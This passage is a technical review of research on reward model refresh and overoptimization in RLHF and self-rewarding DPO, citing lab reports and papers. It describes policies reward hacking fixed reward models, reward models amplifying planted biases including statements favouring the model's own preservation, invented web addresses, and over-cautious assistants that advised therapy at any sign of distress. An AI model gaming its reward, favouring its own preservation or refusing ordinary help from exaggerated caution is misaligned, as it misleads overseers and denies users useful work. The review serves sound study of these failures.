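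With a fixed reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1.0 around step 120, and accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems began to collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 54.6% on that set and ended at 29.7%. With the updated reward model, it ended at 58.1%, and the training reward stayed near 0.5. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed at about 89.7%. This fits the case for refresh, because it suggests that updating a reward model can make it much harder for the current policy to exploit even when its accuracy on a standard test does not change.

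But Hong and colleagues could easily get labels that were almost always right, which preference training can't. They could also use the checker directly as the reward, and when they did, the same policy reached 57.6% without collapsing. Their result shows that frequent updates with reliable labels can stop reward hacking in a small model, but not that human choices between two essays would do the same.

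The largest of these experiments is from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma policy of 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices, and also judged the results. They compared three schedules:

- The offline method collected all its choices from the starting policy and then optimized once.
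- The periodic method retrained the reward model after every 25,600 choices and restarted both models from their initial parameters each time.
- The online method updated both models after every 64 choices and carried them forward.

Both methods that used fresh data did much better than the offline one. The online method also avoided the failure that Wolf and colleagues had seen in their continued policies, but only after a modification. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, despite the constant supply of new labels. Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop but somewhat reduced performance. Adding a small positive number, $\epsilon$, to every reinforcement signal prevented the drop.

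The effect of $\epsilon$ is easiest to see by adding up the updates for a pair of answers taken in both orders. If the reward model gives answer $y$ a probability $p$ of beating $y'$, the combined update to the policy, leaving out the KL term, is

$$\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\nabla\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi(y')\big] + \epsilon\,\nabla\big[\log\pi(y)+\log\pi(y')\big].$$

The first term only widens the gap between the two answers. It can do this while both become less likely, which moves probability towards answers that nobody has compared. The second term makes both sampled answers more likely, which counters that drift. If that drift is why the earlier algorithms failed, a better reward model alone would not have fixed them, because the problem was partly in the optimizer. The published curves don't show whether this was the cause, because they plot win rates without the proxy reward.

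Nor do they show whether the online method prevented overoptimization. For the offline baseline, the researchers stored checkpoints during optimization and kept the one with the highest win rate on a test set. That is a sensible way to get a strong baseline, but it hides any later decline. Their projection to a million choices has a similar limitation. They fitted the win rate with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

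which can only rise with the number of choices $n$ when $a$ and $b$ are positive. A curve of this form cannot predict a peak, whatever the policy would really do.

A smaller result supports the same conclusion. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternated between updating the policy and the reward model, and both were still improving in the second round. Wolf's team saw gains flatten only after the third round, so two rounds are too few to tell much.

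| Study | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | Four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps, restarted each time | 7-billion reward model | Gold score turns negative |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Up to 300,000 sampled answers | 8-billion reward model | Ends 9 to 28 points lower on summaries |
| Hong and colleagues | 1 and 1.5 billion | Ten passes over 10,000 problems | Answer keys | Collapses around step 120 |
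| Asghari and colleagues | 9 billion | Up to 200,000 choices | Simulator that also labels | Only the best checkpoint kept |

### Faults that survive retraining

Fresh comparisons can correct a fault only if they expose it and the reward model can learn the correction. Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when one of these conditions fails.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note that the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns. A policy trained to fully account for this would avoid answers that the current reward model overrates, because retraining will lower their scores. PPO treats the reward model as fixed, so it trains the policy to give those answers. The researchers argue that retraining on them can then reinforce the reward model's errors instead of removing them, a failure they call alignment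 collapse.

Their remedy is to add the missing foresight as a correction to the reward. In its simplest form the correction is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $U$ the true value of the answer and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. The first factor measures how much the reward model overrates the answer. The second measures how strongly its score would respond to training on that answer. Since nobody knows $U$, a practical version looks at how the reward model's score for the answer changed in the last update. If the score has just gone down, the answer was probably overrated, and the policy gets less credit for it.

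In a ten-dimensional toy problem with a known optimum, ordinary retraining approached the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and enlarging it helped the ordinary method considerably. The theory therefore identifies a condition under which refresh can fail, but doesn't imply that it usually does.

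The language-model test is less conclusive. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations, each time sampling eight answers and training on the best one. Another 1-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the researchers updated only the reward model's final layer. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, a 9-billion-parameter judge preferred the practical version of the correction 242 times and ordinary retraining 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the simulated preferences while selecting answers won 440 to 256. Because these comparisons use only the final policies, they show that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary run ever got worse.

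*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies how preference comparisons can teach a reward model to favor an unwanted feature. A label records which answer is better but not why, so if a policy's better answers also tend to have the feature, the reward model learns to credit it along with the quality of the answer. To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy whose good answers tended to mention "AI" while its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, compared with 0.12% in which only the rejected answer did.

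When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. Under PPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. With best-of-n sampling, the same process amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and statements favouring the model's own preservation. The amplification disappeared when the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers equally good.

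They also tried five rounds of refresh, restarting from the initial policy and pooling all the comparisons. In the second and third rounds, the bias grew as quickly as in the first. By then, the policy supplying the new answers mentioned AI almost every time, so both answers in a typical pair contained the word and the label could not penalize it. These pairs still diluted the earlier data, and by the fifth round both the bias and the win rate grew much more slowly.

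This case shows that a gold score can be a poor test of whether refresh is working. In the first round, GPT-4.1 rated the policy more highly as the bias spread, because the answers were improving in other respects, so the result did not meet the definition used for overoptimization. Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. In a further test, however, training still amplified the bias when only 5% of pairs had the link. Refresh therefore does not reliably fix faults that are correlated with good answers, because the policy may stop producing the contrasting examples that would reveal them.

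### How much more data can buy

Each round of refresh also adds comparisons, which would help somewhat even if they weren't fresh. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much. They find that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, meaning the furthest that the policy may move from its starting point.

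The law comes from a simple model. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers are relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

One term inside the minimum comes from the KL budget, which limits how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of $n$ random answers raises the expected reward by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ and uses about $\log n$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a gain of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other term comes from the data, which limit how many answers the policy has information about. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Given the data, every other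 answer has only average expected reward, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers it has data on. The expected reward of that best answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of relevant answers.

Suppose the data are the limiting factor and $p$ is close to one. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22.$$

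Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1 million, raises the achievable true gain by about 22%. Another hundredfold increase, to 100 million, would add about 15%. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, from about 9 to 14 nats in the first case. Optimizing beyond that budget brings no more true gain and risks overoptimization. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the first increase adds about 41%, because the smaller dataset then contains so few relevant answers.

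To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to select among up to 8,192 answers from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm, 80.3% for a square-root law and 57.1% for a straight line. These results support slow growth more strongly than they support the law's exact form. The experiment selected answers without training the policy, so it doesn't show how a long reinforcement learning run would behave.

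According to the law, quadrupling the comparisons in the experiment by Wolf's team, from 1,000 to 4,000, should raise the achievable peak by about 10%. That could explain some of the advantage of pooling the data, but it can't explain why runs trained only on the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, since their number of comparisons never grew.

The law does not limit what refresh can achieve. Its proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of their rewards. Refresh violates this assumption because the policy that writes the new answers has already learned from earlier labels, so its answers are better than average before anyone compares them. The law's underlying model also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a good answer gives no information about where to find a better one, whereas refresh depends on that information. Aouad and colleagues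 leave adaptive collection of preferences to future work.

The experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that adaptive collection can beat the ordinary rate. In its most efficient version, 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of two answers would win, and the algorithm collected a label for the pair on which their predictions differed most. This took fewer than 20,000 labels to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected offline. The savings in labels are large, but the gains in quality may be much smaller. If the offline runs followed the square-root-logarithmic law, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would raise their gain by about 11%, and going from a million to a billion would raise it by about 22%.

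## What companies have reported about repeated reward refresh

In the controlled experiments, the largest policy had 9 billion parameters, and a model or an automatic checker stood in for human labellers. Companies have run the same loop with paid labellers and much larger policies. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming", which may be why companies have produced so much of the evidence with human labellers. Four accounts from 2022 to 2024 describe how companies ran the loop.

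### OpenAI's InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that collecting comparisons, training the reward model and optimizing the policy "can be iterated continuously", but they did only a little of this themselves. Most of their comparisons came from policies trained only on human demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with PPO.

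Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The researchers used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each policy started from a model trained on demonstrations and generated 256,000 answers during PPO, in 500 batches of 512.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. A second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the labellers who trained it. But GPT-3 had no RLHF, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the few fresh samples.

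The same training lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some ordinary text prediction into PPO reduced these drops but barely changed labellers' preferences, so human ratings alone would probably not have revealed the decline.

### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made refresh a central part of the method. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The comparisons came in three stages:

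- A model without RLHF wrote the replies for 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- Best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, usually with n = 16, supplied another 52,000 and 2,000.
- RLHF policies, which the researchers updated roughly weekly for about five weeks, supplied 22,000 more, all on helpfulness.

Only the third stage refreshed the reward model with comparisons from policies trained by reinforcement learning, and it supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons. In each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and restarted training for both the reward model and the policy. Wolf and colleagues later found restarting to be the most robust choice in their small-scale experiments. The Anthropic team also expected RLHF to make a policy's answers too similar to yield varied comparisons, so they had crowdworkers talk to snapshots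 from several stages of training at once.

The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. The policies typically stayed within 100 nats of their starting point.

### One dataset, two reward models

While the fresh comparisons were coming in, the same team ran the split-data test that Lambert describes to see how long a policy could train against a fixed reward model. They split the roughly 140,000 comparisons from the first two stages into halves and trained a reward model on each. One supplied the reward for PPO, while the other only scored the policy's answers.

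They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the reward model used for training always had 52 billion parameters, and in the other it was the same size as the policy. Answers could be at most 32 tokens long, which is a sentence or two.

To put the two models' scores on a common zero, the researchers subtracted from each model's scores its own average on a fixed set of several thousand samples. If $r_1$ is the adjusted score used for training and $r_2$ the adjusted score used for measurement, the gap after $t$ training samples is

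$$G(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r_1(y) - r_2(y)\big].$$

The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. They then diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the policy the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

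Comparing scores with a held-out reward model doesn't reveal errors that both models make. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, so a policy that learned to invent addresses could raise both scores without opening a gap between them. Bai and colleagues called the test "not conclusive" because of these correlated failures. The reward may therefore have started to overstate quality well before 150,000 samples.

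The second score can keep rising, only more slowly than the first, so the divergence shows growing overestimation but not necessarily a fall in quality or overoptimization. The figure of 150,000 samples is also not a general limit. Each reward model learned from only half of the data, which probably made the divergence start earlier, while the cap on answer length may have delayed it by leaving the policy less room to exploit.

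### A matched run without fresh comparisons

Bai and colleagues also ran the most useful company experiment on refresh. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage, and another using the same settings and total number of comparisons, but with about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one trained using all three stages.

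Neither more data nor better settings can explain that result, but better labelling might explain part of it, since the researchers suspected that their crowdworkers' quality improved over the project. The mixture also drew as heavily on best-of-n answers as on answers from RLHF policies, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain required the weekly loop. The judges came from the workforce that supplied the training labels, and that workforce agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

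Even with refresh, the reward model overestimated how much the policy improved. The team converted the reward model's scores for the final run into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and compared them with ratings computed from crowdworkers' choices. The policy improved substantially by the crowdworkers' ratings, but much less than the reward model had predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the reward model scored single replies to prepared conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. The researchers also attributed some of it to genuine errors by the reward model.

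The team's clearest case of overoptimization involved harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by advising users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of distress. These policies scored very high on harmlessness but were much less useful. The weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness, so the reward model could not learn directly from them what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

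### Llama 2 and its five versions

Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators supplied 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, and more than half arrived in the final four weeks. Before each round of tuning, Meta gathered new comparisons of answers from the latest policies, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar answers.

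Meta produced five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At first it used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the policy on answers chosen by best-of-n. After V4 it added PPO, running 200 to 400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 answers in all. Anthropic's two reward models diverged within that range, but the set-ups differ too much to apply that figure to Meta's runs. Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Each version started again from the base model but built on earlier progress by learning from answers that previous versions had written.

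V3, which had learned only from V2's answers, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta noticed this by examining the outputs, and reported that training on the best answers from all previous versions solved such problems.

Meta first used scores from its latest reward models to choose among candidate models in each round, and later had human raters check the major versions. The final policy's lead over ChatGPT was largest when measured by Meta's own reward models. It was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the win rate was still above 60%. Human raters, working with a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. The different prompts may explain some of this pattern, but we would also expect it if part of the gain in reward were not a gain in quality.

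Meta checked for overoptimization by scoring its policies with an additional reward model, trained on a variety of public datasets, to see whether its own measure had drifted away from human preferences. It saw no divergence, and hypothesized that "iterative model updates may be helping to prevent this". This is the most direct support for refresh in the four accounts, but Meta offered it as a guess. The check was also only partly independent, because Meta's own reward models had learned from public comparison data.

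The later comparisons may also have been less informative. As the policies improved, annotators more often rated the preferred answer only negligibly better, or were unsure. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' preference on 80.7% of pairs where they saw a significant difference, but on only 54.7% of these near-ties, barely above chance. If later pairs are less informative, each round of refresh needs more of them to correct the reward model by the same amount.

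### Six rounds for Llama 3

Llama 3 is the largest policy in the four accounts, at 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared answers from two different models, and Meta discarded pairs whose answers were too similar. It trained the reward model on all available comparisons and used mainly the latest ones for DPO. Meta reports what percentage of the comparisons fell into each category, with general English at 82%, but not the total number. It describes fine-tuning from pre-trained checkpoints, which suggests that each round restarted the policy.

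The reward model played a smaller part in this than it does in PPO. Meta used it to filter training data and to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt as a fine-tuning example. DPO trained on the annotators' choices without using the reward model. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and performed better.

Picking the best of 10 answers moves the output distribution only 1.4 nats from the sampling policy, and picking the best of 30 moves it 2.4. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n curve out to about 10 nats. DPO moved the Llama policy further, but it didn't optimize against the reward model. Llama 3 shows that a company can refresh a reward model six times at very large scale. It's weak evidence that refresh prevented overoptimization, because a reward model that was never refreshed might also have held up under so little optimization.

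| Model | Policy | Length | Gold measure | Run without refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.3 to 175 billion | 256,000 answers | Labellers, including a new group | None |
| Anthropic's assistant | 52 billion | About five weeks of roughly weekly rounds | Crowdworkers | Equal number of older comparisons, less preferred |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Five versions, with up to 400 PPO updates | GPT-4 and human raters | None |
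| Llama 3 | 8 to 405 billion | Six rounds of best-of-n selection and DPO | Benchmarks, which also guided the data mix | None |

### Mixed rewards in later reports

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe rewards with several sources. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rules, a judge that compares answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a similar mixture of rules, a reward model, and a language model that critiques answers. A rule that checks an answer's format stays just as accurate when the policy changes, so unlike a reward model, it doesn't need refreshing. But when a policy trained on such a mixture does well, it is harder to tell what kept it from exploiting the learned part of the reward.

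*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a later model in the same series, reports adding answers written by human experts as a guide to style and quality. It says that optimizing on model-written answers alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic text. Fresh comparisons between two such answers might not fix this, since both would have the same fault, while a human-written answer provides the missing contrast.

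A technical report may call training "online" or "iterative" even when people supplied no new preferences. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaced human labellers with preference models built from public datasets, because open-source developers can rarely afford human feedback during training. This kind of loop collects new answers, but the preference models' errors remain. Baldo and colleagues also use no new human labels, because they update only their list of penalties, dropping those that the policy no longer triggers.

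### From better versions to tamed overoptimization

It is tempting to reason that each refreshed version was better than the last, so refresh must have brought overoptimization under control. The conclusion doesn't follow, even if every version really was better. Let $g_k(t)$ be the gold score of version $k$ after $t$ steps of optimization, and $t_k$ the step at which the company stopped. A series of improving versions means that

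$$g_1(t_1) < g_2(t_2) < g_3(t_3) < \cdots$$

Overoptimization concerns how a single $g_k(t)$ changes as $t$ grows. If the company stops each run near its peak, the released versions can keep improving even though every run would have declined soon afterwards if training had continued.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning shows how large such gains could be. At its peak, the gold score is

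$$b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak from 5.0 to 10.9. A larger set of comparisons could lower $b$ this much even if the starting policy had written all the answers. Yet each version would lose the same share of its peak gain if optimization continued to twice the distance at which it peaked. We therefore can't tell from the size of the improvement between versions how much of its gain a version would keep under longer training.

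Meta also changed much more than the freshness of the comparisons during the Llama projects, and any of these changes could have made a later version better. For Llama 2, the weekly batches of comparisons grew 45-fold, annotators moved on to harder prompts, and Meta added PPO to rejection sampling late in the project. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex as the policy improved. It wrote rules to remove excessive emojis and exclamation marks from the training data, and cut back on overused apologies. It also averaged the parameters of models from different experiments at every stage. The base model changed between the two projects too.

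Selecting checkpoints makes a decline even harder to see. Meta stopped Llama 2's PPO runs early, and for Llama 3 it usually sampled new answers from the best checkpoint of the previous round. Both practices make sense for building a product, but they keep the part of the curve where quality declines out of the published record. Anthropic's matched experiment avoids most of these problems and supports the weak form of the optimistic view, that fresher comparisons produce a better policy.

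An optimist could reply that companies need a better model at the end of each round, not a policy they can optimize forever. Restarting the policy, stopping early and reading the outputs all help them get that better model. If overoptimization had been a serious obstacle, Meta should have run into it over five versions of Llama 2 and six rounds of Llama 3, and it would hardly have kept paying for more than a million comparisons that didn't help.

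This is a fair argument about the models of 2022 to 2024, and the human ratings support it. Overoptimization was manageable for companies that could afford frequent labels and were willing to stop training early. But stopping early would have limited the damage with or without refresh, so we can't tell from the products' success how much refresh contributed. We also can't tell whether the same methods would work for much longer runs, since Llama 2's PPO stage ran for at most 400 updates and Llama 3's final recipe did not use PPO.

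## Models that supply their own preference labels over several rounds

Meta paid for more than a million human comparisons while it refreshed Llama 2's reward models. Having a language model do the labelling costs much less, and in the cheapest version the policy labels its own answers. Researchers call this loop iterative preference optimization. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
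2. A labeller picks a better and a worse answer to form a preference pair. The labeller can be a reward model, another language model or the policy itself.
3. DPO or a related method trains the policy on the pairs, and the new policy starts the next round.

### How DPO overoptimizes without a separate reward model

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective. For a given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes it is

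$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers, so developers can fit the policy to the preference pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

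In DPO, the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, in which an answer's reward depends on how much training has raised its probability. Like an ordinary reward model, it extrapolates to new answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so DPO, like other pairwise updates, can drift towards answers that nobody compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed this drift in experiments.

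*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. There are two labels, one marking the first answer as better than the second and the other marking the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets that condition, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third answer, which no label covers, and splits the rest equally between the first two.

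The same researchers measured the effect in policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the pass, about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

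The smallest policy declined almost at once. The largest was more robust, and it showed little or no decline when trained with a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. Under DPO, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, so a developer who watched only the training statistics could miss the peak in win rate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, had already raised the possibility that a slight drop in one of its own curves was overoptimization.

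All these preference pairs were fixed in advance. New pairs should help, as they do in reward refresh, but only if the labeller recognizes which new answers are bad.

### Labels from a separate model

Online AI feedback collects new labels throughout training. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy generates two answers, a separate language model picks one, and a DPO-style update follows. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later found that an AI labeller agrees with people more often when it gives scores than when it only picks a winner. The paper's score-based method also beat online AI feedback in evaluations with GPT-4 Turbo and on MT-Bench.

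Dong and colleagues' published recipe runs DPO in rounds, using a Bradley–Terry reward model to label preferences. That reward model stays fixed, as *SeRL* (2025) notes, but fresh answers still help. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, though it required much more computation.

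How much a policy improves in such a loop depends heavily on the labeller. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter policy was still improving after three rounds. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a reward model on preference data, as a developer with human labels would have to. Online training against that reward model barely improved on the starting policy, as measured by a much stronger 340-billion-parameter reward model.

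### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

The best-known experiments without an outside labeller date from 2024. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. They count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning, so the model labelled its own answers in only two rounds.

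*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method to four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It added a third role for the policy, which compares pairs of its own judgements and is trained with DPO to prefer the better one. To control length, the researchers chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. They also ran self-rewarding with the same length control but without judge training.

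The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters. A GPT-4 model judged all three runs. The win rates are length-controlled in the 8-billion-parameter columns and raw in the 70-billion-parameter column.

| DPO rounds | Self-Rewarding, 70 billion | Self-Rewarding, 8 billion | Meta-Rewarding, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% (1,092) | 25.5% (1,943) | 25.5% (1,943) |
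| 1 | 15.4% (1,552) | 26.9% (1,983) | 27.9% (1,949) |
| 2 | 20.4% (2,552) | 30.4% (1,940) | 32.7% (2,001) |
| 3 | Not run | 34.9% (1,967) | 35.5% (2,064) |
| 4 | Not run | 35.5% (2,005) | 39.4% (2,003) |

In the 70-billion-parameter run, answers became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 judges tend to favour longer answers, so the doubled win rate overstates the improvement by an unknown amount. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, in groups of three, without knowing which model wrote which. In these comparisons, later versions had a larger lead over a fine-tuned baseline.

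Results on tests with answer keys were less favourable. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics, from 57.5% to 53.1% on hard science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. The researchers attributed the drops to training prompts that had little to do with these tests. They called their results preliminary and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

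The 8-billion-parameter runs are better evidence of real gains, because response length hardly changed. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding rose from 25.1% after the first round to 29.1% after the fourth. Self-rewarding on its own fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, well within the margin of error of about two points.

Training the judge worked for only two rounds. By the second round, the policy preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. In rounds three and four, the researchers trained only the policy's answering, not its judging. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not stay higher.

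### Three ways for progress to end

Researchers use words such as "collapse", "saturation" and "degradation" for three different outcomes:

- **The gains stop.** Quality levels off, and further rounds do little good or harm.
- **The labels stop carrying information.** The labeller can no longer tell the two answers in a pair apart, whether or not quality has peaked.
- **The gold score falls.** If the proxy reward is still rising, this is overoptimization.

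Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, offer the clearest account of how labels lose information. In DPO, the gradient for a pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference in implicit reward. If the policy represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the terms in the square brackets nearly cancel and training has little effect. The researchers ran four rounds of self-rewarding with an 8-billion-parameter policy and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold.

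A small gap between two answers also makes each label less informative. Suppose a labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer is 1.8 points better, the labeller picks it 86% of the time, and each label carries about 0.41 bits of information. If it is only 0.2 points better, the labeller picks it 55% of the time, and each label carries about 0.007 bits, nearly 60 times less.

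Yet the policy's length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, kept rising over the four rounds, from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. The shrinking gap may explain why progress slowed, but these results don't show overoptimization.

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that takes many of the rejected answers from the original policy, so that chosen and rejected answers stay easy to tell apart. It also takes some chosen answers from a temporary policy trained one step ahead. The win rate reached 27.9% in two rounds, and a 70-billion-parameter version reached 38.7%, against 35.6% for ordinary self-rewarding. However, if the policy develops a new fault, the fault may appear only in the chosen answers, and DPO would then reinforce it.

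Loss of diversity has a similar effect. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that answers became less varied over the rounds under every iterative method it tested, including iterative DPO. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identified one cause by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. When the labels came from an answer key, repeated sampling kept finding correct solutions to as many problems as before. When they came from a 72-billion-parameter model, it found correct solutions to fewer problems, because the policy settled on some wrong answers that the larger model had accepted. A stronger judge therefore didn't prevent this loss as long as it still made mistakes.

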